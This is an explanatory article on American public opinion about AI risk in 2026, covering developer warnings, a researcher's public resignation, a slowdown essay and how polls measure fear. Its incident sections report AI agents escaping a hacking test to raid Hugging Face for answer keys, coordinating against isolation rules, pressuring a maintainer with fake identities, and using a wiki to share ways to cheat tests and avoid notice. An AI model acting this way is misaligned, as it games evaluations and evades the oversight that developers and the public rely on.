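# Public Opinion on AI Risk: How People Judge Developers' Warnings and Whistleblowers, and How Policymakers Respond

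## The warnings of 2026 and how pollsters measure the reaction

Public opinion on AI risk is what people believe about the harm that artificial intelligence might do, and what they want companies and governments to do about it. The harms range from lost jobs and fraud to existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends its control over its own future. Hardly anyone can check the more extreme risks for themselves, so people rely on the news and on insiders, who for some years have been telling them to worry. A developer warning is a public statement by an AI company, or by someone who leads or works at one, that the technology it builds could cause grave harm. These warnings are hard to judge because the speaker knows more about the technology than almost anyone else but also has a commercial interest in it.

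Warnings like these date back a few years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

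The warnings of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents, models that use tools and can work through many steps on their own, took harmful actions that nobody had authorized. A researcher then publicly resigned, and several company heads called for slower development. Poll respondents can react only to what they have had a chance to hear, so the dates when these events became public matter more here than the dates when they happened, which were sometimes months earlier.

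| Became public (2026) | Event | When it took place |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models broke into Hugging Face | July |
| July 28 | Over 1,200 AI company employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | July |
| August 26 | Outside investigators report how many agents took part in the Hugging Face attack | July 7–13 |
| Before September 4 | The UK AI Security Institute reports unsanctioned actions by agents it was testing | July 25–28 |
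| September 4 | Reuters reports that agents took over a German-language wiki | From May, for about two months |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 8 |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown | September 12 |

### Three incidents

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody counted three major incidents as of September 9. The best known involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. In mid-July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems, and a week later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet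 and entered Hugging Face's production database to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI later said that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services, and a few more accounts during other tests, but that it had found nothing else as severe.

The scale of the attack on Hugging Face became known only at the end of August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. About 700 agents had taken part over six days, rather than the one or two agents suggested by earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Moody, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find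 that a few had slipped out. Cotra had also assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answer keys, but they had found a general way to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) places that discovery within the first four hours.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The investigators had a few days in the company's offices to examine a window of roughly one week. The terms excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that window closed. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry that begins after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal complained more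 generally that groups like METR depend on the companies for access, and so have to weigh how hard they can push. None of this casts doubt on the figures for the week in question, but OpenAI set the limits on what the public could learn.

The second incident involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases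 harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

Moody groups this with the other incidents in which agents evaded containment in their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run them, but AISI expressly denies that this happened. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. AISI also cautioned that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and could not tell how far the agents' outputs reflected an assumption that the exercise was fictional. It still judged the behavior "possible, sustained, and new".

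The third incident happened first but became public last. On September 4, the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter wrote in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had used the pages as a message board to share ways to cheat on tests and avoid notice, and about half of the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages. The direct victims were the moderators of a small website, so the story's force came more from OpenAI's silence than from the damage.

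Accounts of that silence differ. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair, but Moody wrote that the company had known for many months. The researchers saw the activity stop abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It called the episode a case of misalignment (an AI system's failure to follow human intentions), similar to others it had already disclosed, and pointed out that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. Nolan noted that no American law required OpenAI to report it. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report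 serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but did not confirm when.

Three cases had drawn attention, but many more had probably occurred. Anthropic disclosed break-outs of its own in the summer. METR had already documented dozens of further cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Within hours of the wiki report, volunteers began finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

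The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the new tools' power, but that theory fits the record poorly. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI did, a government institute found and published the second incident, and outsiders discovered the third while the company was, according to Reuters, keeping it quiet. The suspicion can't be dismissed entirely, because a company might still benefit from a reputation for dangerous power no matter who breaks the news.

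### The dispute over "rogue"

The press settled on the word "rogue" for these incidents. Reuters wrote of "rogue OpenAI agents", Axios used the same adjective, and Scientific American ran the headline *AI agents went rogue again*. Moody objects that the word is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that attracts clicks but hinders understanding, because it hides a number of important issues.

AISI's own account gives the objection a fair amount of support. The agents were trying to finish a task that people had set them. Staff had left internet access open, had not told the agents to avoid using it for other purposes, and in some runs had written the instructions so badly that the agent worked on the assumption that no legitimate solution existed. The word "rogue" suggests that the agents turned against the people they worked for, and it draws attention away from whoever designed the test and was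 supposed to be watching it.

But AISI did not think the set-up explained everything. In some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, and nobody had ever told it to deceive anyone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the wiki messages for Reuters, went further than the headlines and compared the messages to the operation of an underground network. Amodei called the Hugging Face agents a "fanatically devoted collective". AISI and OpenAI used drier terms, "unsanctioned" and "misalignment" respectively, and OpenAI's choice also suited its interests. All of them are describing unauthorized actions, but they differ over how much to read into those actions. "Rogue-AI incident" is best taken as the press's name for the events.

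### Coxon's resignation, and whether it was whistleblowing

On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability.

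Coxon's argument was narrower than the widely repeated phrase. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, but he did not accuse either company of faking it. He argued that researchers see the danger but continue because they believe a competitor will go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this kind of decision alone. In an interview with Mills (2026) for the Axios story *Scoop*, Coxon said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had given up his equity in the company to leave, and he said he was leaving the industry too.

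The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The blogger paddo wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that by September 13 the thread had 169 million views, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over safety. X counts views, and one person can account for several, so the AP's count of people is probably too high. The audience was also worldwide, and only a survey can show how many American adults had heard of Coxon a week later.

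Two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon in agreement, the Associated Press reported. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic, despite its efforts, had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can test against a track record. But the reply is hard to dismiss as evidence of what staff believe, because Hubinger gave his name and risked his job. Even Amodei, according to paddo, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

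Reporters immediately called Coxon a whistleblower, and the word appears in the headline of the interview by Mills. In everyday speech, a whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to the public or an authority, and Coxon more or less fits that definition. The legal meaning is narrower and covers only protected disclosures. No single American statute protects every employee who speaks up. Separate laws cover different subjects, and they typically protect someone who suffers retaliation for reporting a suspected violation or a specific danger to a regulator or a superior. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

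Coxon's act doesn't fit that description well. He posted publicly on X and, as far as has been reported, did not take his complaint to any authority. He mainly offered his judgment that two companies were being reckless and an account of what their researchers privately think, and Hubinger's reply suggests that little of this was secret. Coxon also left by choice, so there was no reported dismissal for a court to reverse. "Public resignation" is a safer term for leaving a company while openly criticizing it, with or without disclosing confidential facts. Someone who resigns publicly can also be a whistleblower, for example by filing a protected report with a regulator, and some statutes protect warnings about public safety more broadly than others.

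The unnamed people who told Reuters about the wiki came closer to the everyday idea of whistleblowing, since they revealed a fact their company had withheld, but whistleblower statutes often do not cover talking to a journalist. The "Right to Warn" letter had argued in 2024 that ordinary protections were inadequate because they deal with illegal acts, and much of what worried its signers about AI broke no law.

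### The slowdown essay and the industry's reply

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words. On July 28, he and more than 1,200 other employees of the leading AI companies had already signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. In his September essay, Amodei no longer treated that need as hypothetical.

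In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He conceded that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but said a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, though he gave no calculation to support this forecast.

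His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could verify its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. The third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified.

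Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 but wanted a slowdown in 2026. He explained that the older models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones, and compared working on those risks then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thought even a year or two of extra time might greatly reduce the risk. He also made clear that he wanted to slow development, not halt it. This distinction matters for polls because a respondent who favors "slowing" AI may not favor stopping it.

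Support came within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and also promised access for outside evaluators. Berkowitz also reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and notes that Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Altman later said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has real costs.

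Not everyone in the industry agreed. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, criticized Amodei's motive. He saw Amodei as making a case for stopping open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and run, and for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

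In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a similar suspicion from the other direction. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and wanted regulation to change those incentives, but he questioned whether the industry should police itself. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

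Karpf and Palihapitiya have identified a real conflict of interest, and a slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit the leading company. But that does not easily explain why Altman, whose company was behind, would agree to one, or why Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the same day for a national law that could block unsafe models, including Anthropic's. Neither point proves sincerity, since a company may ask for a law it does not expect to get, and a rival may agree to slow down because agreeing requires little of it.

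There has been some follow-through since. By November, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei also proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still regarded stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What a poll can measure

Within days, pollsters were asking people how afraid they were, what they wanted done, and whether they trusted the heads of the companies. Readers need some knowledge of how polls work to interpret the results.

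Pollsters question a sample, commonly one or two thousand people, and use the answers to estimate what all adults think. The reliability of the estimate depends first on how those people were recruited. For a probability panel, the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random and invites the people who live or answer there, so nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center and Gallup maintain panels of this kind. People choose to join an opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, perhaps after seeing an advertisement and often for a small reward. Opt-in polls are cheap and quick, which is useful when editors want figures within days of a news event, but nobody knows what chance a given person had of being included. People who like answering surveys online may differ from their neighbors, and this could matter in polls about AI because time spent online could well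 shape opinion on it.

Either kind of sample will contain too many of some people and too few of others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose that half of a sample have a university degree, compared with 40% of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 (40 divided by 50) and each non-graduate as 1.2 (60 divided by 50). If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others favor a proposal, the raw result is 50% and the weighted result is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40, or 48%. Pollsters usually weight on several traits at once, such as age, sex, race, region, education and past vote. The correction works only for traits the pollster has measured and has population figures for. If people who are anxious about AI are more likely to finish a survey about it than others of the same age and education, the sample will still contain too many anxious people after weighting by age and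 education.

Readers can check a news story about a poll against the topline, the pollster's published table of exact question wording and overall results. A reported 70% who are worried may combine the "very worried" and the "somewhat worried", and a report that people want AI "paused" may be based on a question about slowing it down. The topline usually also gives the dates when the poll was conducted. A poll that closed on September 7 could capture reactions to the news about the wiki but not to the news about Coxon.

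Then there is the margin of error, the range within which random sampling alone could move a result. For a simple random sample at the usual 95% confidence the formula is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of people who give a certain answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people questioned. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much p would bounce around if the pollster drew many samples of the same size from the same population. About 95% of those samples would land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, hence the multiplier. Pollsters normally quote the figure for p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 and the margin is widest. With 1,000 respondents, 0.25/1,000 is 0.00025, its square root is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. With 2,000 respondents the same steps give 2.2 points. Doubling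 the sample does not halve the margin, because n sits under a square root; that takes four times as many people. The size of the country does not enter into it, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole.

If 50% of 1,000 people say they fear that AI will end humanity, the margin of sampling error is 3.1 points, so the true figure plausibly lies between about 47% and 53% if sampling is the only source of error. For an answer that only 10% give, the margin is 1.9 points. Margins are larger for subgroups. If the sample includes 250 people under 30, the margin for them alone is 6.2 points. The margin is also larger for a change between two polls, because chance affects both. For two separate polls of 1,000 people each, it is about 4.4 points (3.1 times the square root of 2), so a rise from 50% before Coxon's resignation to 53% after it could easily be due to chance.

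The formula assumes a simple random sample in which everyone selected agrees to answer, and no poll of the general public achieves that. Weighting widens the true margin because a few heavily weighted people can sway the result. It is not unusual for weighting to raise the variance by half, which increases a margin of 3.1 points to 3.8. Opt-in panels are not randomly selected, so the formula does not strictly apply to them, and a pollster who quotes a margin for one is assuming that weighting has made the sample behave like a random one. The formula also excludes errors that would remain even if the pollster questioned every adult in the country, such as those caused by leading questions, a question order that influences later answers, careless answers, and acquiescence bias (the tendency to agree with whatever statement is read out). These errors can shift a result by far more than three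 points, and a larger sample does not reduce them.

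## How many people fear that AI could harm humanity

Four national polls on the dangers of AI came out in the United States in the second half of September 2026, shortly after the wiki story, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The share of Americans who fear for humanity's survival is 17%, 38%, 63% or 73%, depending on the poll and on which answers are counted as fear. The figures differ because the pollsters asked about different things, and because they and the press added up the answers in different ways.

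### What the pollsters asked

In the first poll, conducted for Politico, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Respondents rated the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave another answer or did not answer.

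Politico's poll has a stated margin of error of 2.2 points. The formula for a simple random sample gives the same figure for 2,064 people, so the stated margin apparently doesn't account for weighting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from a survey on AI in June and July, does account for weighting. It gives a margin of 4.97 points for a group of 652 people, where the simple formula would give 3.8. A similar adjustment would raise Politico's margin to about 2.8 points, which makes no important difference.

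The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports how concerned adults were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac usually polls by telephone. In July, for example, live interviewers called random landline and cell phone numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This method can reach people who would never join an online panel.

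CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a poll, published on September 18, which found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm could be much less severe than the end of humanity. It would include an AI agent draining a few bank accounts without instructions, so a person could share this worry and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

The September 18–21 edition of The Economist's regular poll with YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called them "very serious". The tables published by The Economist/YouGov (2026) for those dates cover 1,401 registered voters, but the party figures may come from a wider sample of adults. Respondents decide for themselves which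 risks to consider, and these can range from lost jobs to extinction.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico / Public First | September 13–15 | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
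| The Economist/YouGov | September 18–21 | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, Independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |

### How a scale becomes a headline

Quinnipiac offered four answers, and its headline figure of 73% is the sum of the top two. Only 38% of Americans are very concerned about AI threatening human survival, and 60% chose a weaker answer (35 + 14 + 11). A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that six in ten Americans are not very concerned, which would give readers nearly the opposite impression.

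Adding up the top two answers is normal practice, and there is a reasonable case for it. People with the same level of concern may choose different answers, some "very concerned" and others "somewhat concerned", whereas the step from "somewhat concerned" to "not so concerned" is closer to a change of sides. Quinnipiac also reported both figures in its opening sentence. The total can mislead when it appears without those figures and "concerned" is replaced with a stronger word. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described everyone in the total as fearful, although about half of them had said they were only somewhat concerned.

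Coverage treated the Politico results the same way. The 63% total includes the 26% who called the risk moderate, and without them it falls to 37%, short of a majority. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described all 63% as fearful, and the headline on Landymore's article called them "terrified". But respondents had rated a risk, and someone can rate a risk as moderate without fearing it.

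The two polls agree more closely than their headlines suggest. In Politico's poll, 37% chose one of the top two answers, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. If Democrats, Independents and Republicans were equally numerous, the share calling AI's risks "very serious" in the Economist/YouGov poll would be about 42%. So about four in ten Americans chose a strong answer in each poll. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the questions differ, but it suggests that 73% is a poor guide to how many people are seriously alarmed.

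The ten-point gap between Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% may come from how many people in each poll gave no opinion. Nearly everyone in Quinnipiac's poll chose one of the four answers, while about 15% of Politico's respondents fall outside the categories in the press reports. If all of those were undecided, 74% of Politico's respondents with an opinion saw at least a moderate risk (63 out of 85). The same calculation for Quinnipiac also gives 74% (73 out of 98). People on the telephone tend to pick an answer when the interviewer does not offer "don't know", whereas online surveys often show it as an option.

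### Likelihood, concern and seriousness

People can be very concerned about an event they think is unlikely, because concern also depends on how bad the event would be and how often it comes to mind. A homeowner may put the chance of a fire this year at one in several hundred and still pay for insurance every month. People can also call a problem serious because of harm it is already causing. A person could therefore tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, Public First that the risk was very small, and YouGov that AI's risks were very serious because of fraud, without contradicting themselves.

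In an older YouGov poll on nine possible causes of human extinction, the threats ranked somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. Nuclear weapons ranked first on likelihood, with 70% calling them at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. AI ranked third from last at 44%, ahead of only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. But 25% thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction, which suggests that some people answer "somewhat likely" for any threat they can imagine.

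Polls tend to find lower figures when they ask people to commit to a stronger claim. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the online magazine The Argument thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. That poll was taken in late May and early June, before the summer's incidents became public. In a March survey by YouGov, 41% were at least somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's question was much easier to agree with, because it asked about future systems that "could potentially" "threaten" human survival, which falls well short of ending it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could reasonably say that this concerns them. The wording can't account for the whole difference between YouGov's 41% and Quinnipiac's 73%, though,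 because six months of alarming news came between the two polls and YouGov asked about technology in general.

Politico's scale is hard to interpret because nobody knows what probabilities people have in mind when they choose a word. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Some people would call that a significant risk and others a moderate one, and some might answer "almost certain" just to express alarm. Press accounts of the top answer also differ. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", while Landymore writes that they were almost certain AI "could" cause it. The second claim is far weaker, because it only requires being sure that AI is capable of destroying humanity, not that it will.

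In its daily question on September 10, two days after Coxon's resignation, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Those who answer "realistic" are saying only that it is possible, so their share is not comparable with the shares who find extinction likely.

Questions about concern have also drawn criticism. In a discussion of an earlier YouGov survey under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, one reader accepted that YouGov was a reputable pollster but thought that the question's opening words, "How concerned, if at all", probably biased the results. The wording could have this effect because asking about concern implies that there is something to be concerned about, and "if at all" only partly offsets that implication. Answering "somewhat" is also easy, and may feel more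 responsible than dismissing the possibility that the world could end. These effects would push answers upward, but nobody can say by how much without testing different wordings on comparable groups.

### People with AI, or AI on its own

When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it, even though the summer's news was about agents that did things nobody had told them to do. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity. The poll did not offer that answer as a choice, so the true share of people who fear neither may well be higher than 2%.

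Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac who commented on the poll, said that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The figures don't quite support that, because the poll made people choose one risk and didn't measure how much more it worried them. The 52% who chose misuse could all have been nearly as worried about the agents. Choosing misuse also doesn't mean dismissing the agents, since 73% of the same sample were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival.

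CBS News asked about each worry separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. A majority worried about models acting on their own, but even more people had a different worry about the models. Since a majority held each worry, some respondents must have held both. Together, the polls suggest that autonomous AI frightens a large part of the public but isn't what the public fears most.

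This order is not very surprising, because people have long seen criminals and governments misuse technology and don't need a theory of machine behavior to imagine someone doing the same with AI. In YouGov's March survey, far more people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%), children's development (79%) and government surveillance (76%) than about the end of the human race (41%). People can point to past examples of the first four.

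AI that acts on its own and people who misuse AI call for different remedies. Better containment of agents and outside checks on tests, which Amodei and others proposed in September, mainly address the first danger. Someone who mostly fears fraudsters or hostile governments might support those measures and still feel that they don't address the main problem. The two dangers can also overlap. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came out of OpenAI's hacking test, so a respondent could blame either the agents or the people involved.

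Quinnipiac also found that 53% expect AI to bring more harm than good to their own daily lives, and 34% expect the opposite. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 20% of the sample must have had that concern without expecting AI to do them more harm than good from day to day. People seem able to like what AI does for them now while distrusting where it is going. The CBS News poll found a similar mix of optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs.

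### Who is more worried

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, as did 60% of Donald Trump's voters. If the poll included about 600 of each candidate's voters, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 6 points, or 7 after allowing for weighting, so the gap is probably real. Most of Trump's voters saw this risk even though he had publicly played down the danger.

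The gap was much wider in the Economist/YouGov poll, at 24 points between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's figures cover only the strongest answer, while Politico's 70% and 60% also include milder ones, but this doesn't seem to explain the wider gap. According to Landymore, the 17% who gave Politico's strongest answer, "almost certain", were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

A better explanation is probably that the two questions covered different things. People who rated AI's risks as "very serious" could have had in mind jobs, discrimination, the power of large companies or anything else they disliked about AI, and the parties already disagree about much of that. The question was also close to one about whether the government should act. Whether AI might destroy humanity was a more unusual question, and the parties had less of an established position on it.

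YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, however, found a 17-point gap in September, when 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Part of this gap may be due to how people were grouped, since self-described liberals and conservatives often differ more than the two parties' voters, who include many moderates. But the gap has also grown since 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned.

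Concern about AI extended across age groups and both sexes in Politico's poll, according to The Express Tribune. An earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, and Texas Scorecard (2026) describes that figure as consistent across all adult age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), based on a survey in late June, found that young adults had also become less excited about AI.

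Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research and tools on reasoning, used data from October 2025 to try to predict people's overall concern about AI from their personal characteristics. Its statistical model explained 8% of the variation in people's scores. Knowing these characteristics would reduce the typical error in guessing a person's level of concern by about 4%. Being a woman or being spiritual predicted slightly more concern, while political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. The political result seems to conflict with the party gaps of September 2026, but the study was about a year older and its score combined 16 concerns, including one about whether AI systems suffer.

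Concern differs most by how often people use AI. In the older YouGov poll on extinction, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This runs against the common idea that fear comes from unfamiliarity. Using AI may have made people more worried by showing them what it can do. It is just as possible that people who follow technology closely both use AI and hear more warnings about it, or that those who never used AI had not thought much about it. The poll also dates from a time when far fewer people used these tools, so frequent users were a much more unusual group then than in 2026.

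### Cause and depth of belief

Politico's poll can't show whether the recent warnings made people fear AI. Everyone in it answered after Coxon and Amodei had spoken, so there was no group that had missed the news to compare them with. People who feared AI in September may have feared it for years because of films, earlier warnings or dislike of the companies. Even a higher figure when the same pollster repeats a question shows only that opinion changed, not which event changed it. Many readers will still have concluded that the warnings caused the concern, because Quinnipiac introduced its results as coming after "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Landymore went further and wrote that the public "is buying what AI leaders are saying".

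A single poll is also weak evidence of how firmly people hold their opinions. The Argument's poll from the start of the summer allows a rough test, because voters named their two most important issues as well as giving their views on extinction. Only 6% named AI. While 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 25% of all voters thought so and did not name it as a top issue, according to Jain. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, which is barely more than the share among other voters.

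The article's title says that these voters "don't care", which may be too harsh. Someone who expects extinction in a hundred years can sensibly worry more about this month's rent, and someone who thinks nobody can prevent it has little reason to vote on it. With only two choices, people may also have named the problems they expect a politician to act on. But if a quarter of voters took the risk of extinction as seriously as the risk of a fire in their own home, more of them would surely have put AI on the list. Many probably answered honestly but had seldom considered the question before the poll.

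## How question wording and sponsors change support for slowing or regulating AI

When people have seldom thought about a subject, their answers depend partly on the question. This matters more for questions about remedies than about fears, because respondents can't choose a remedy that isn't listed. In September, one poll found that 30% of Americans wanted to stop developing powerful AI, while another reportedly found that 48% favored a pause. In a June survey, 63% of voters supported one ban and 21% of the same voters supported a nearly identical one.

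### Whether AI is moving too fast

Pollsters get fairly consistent answers when they ask only about speed. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Earlier in the year, the figure was similar in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a Fox News poll of registered voters, and an online survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), which polls for Democrats. YouGov got the highest result, 71%, in a May poll for The Economist (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*).

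| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, early in the year | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

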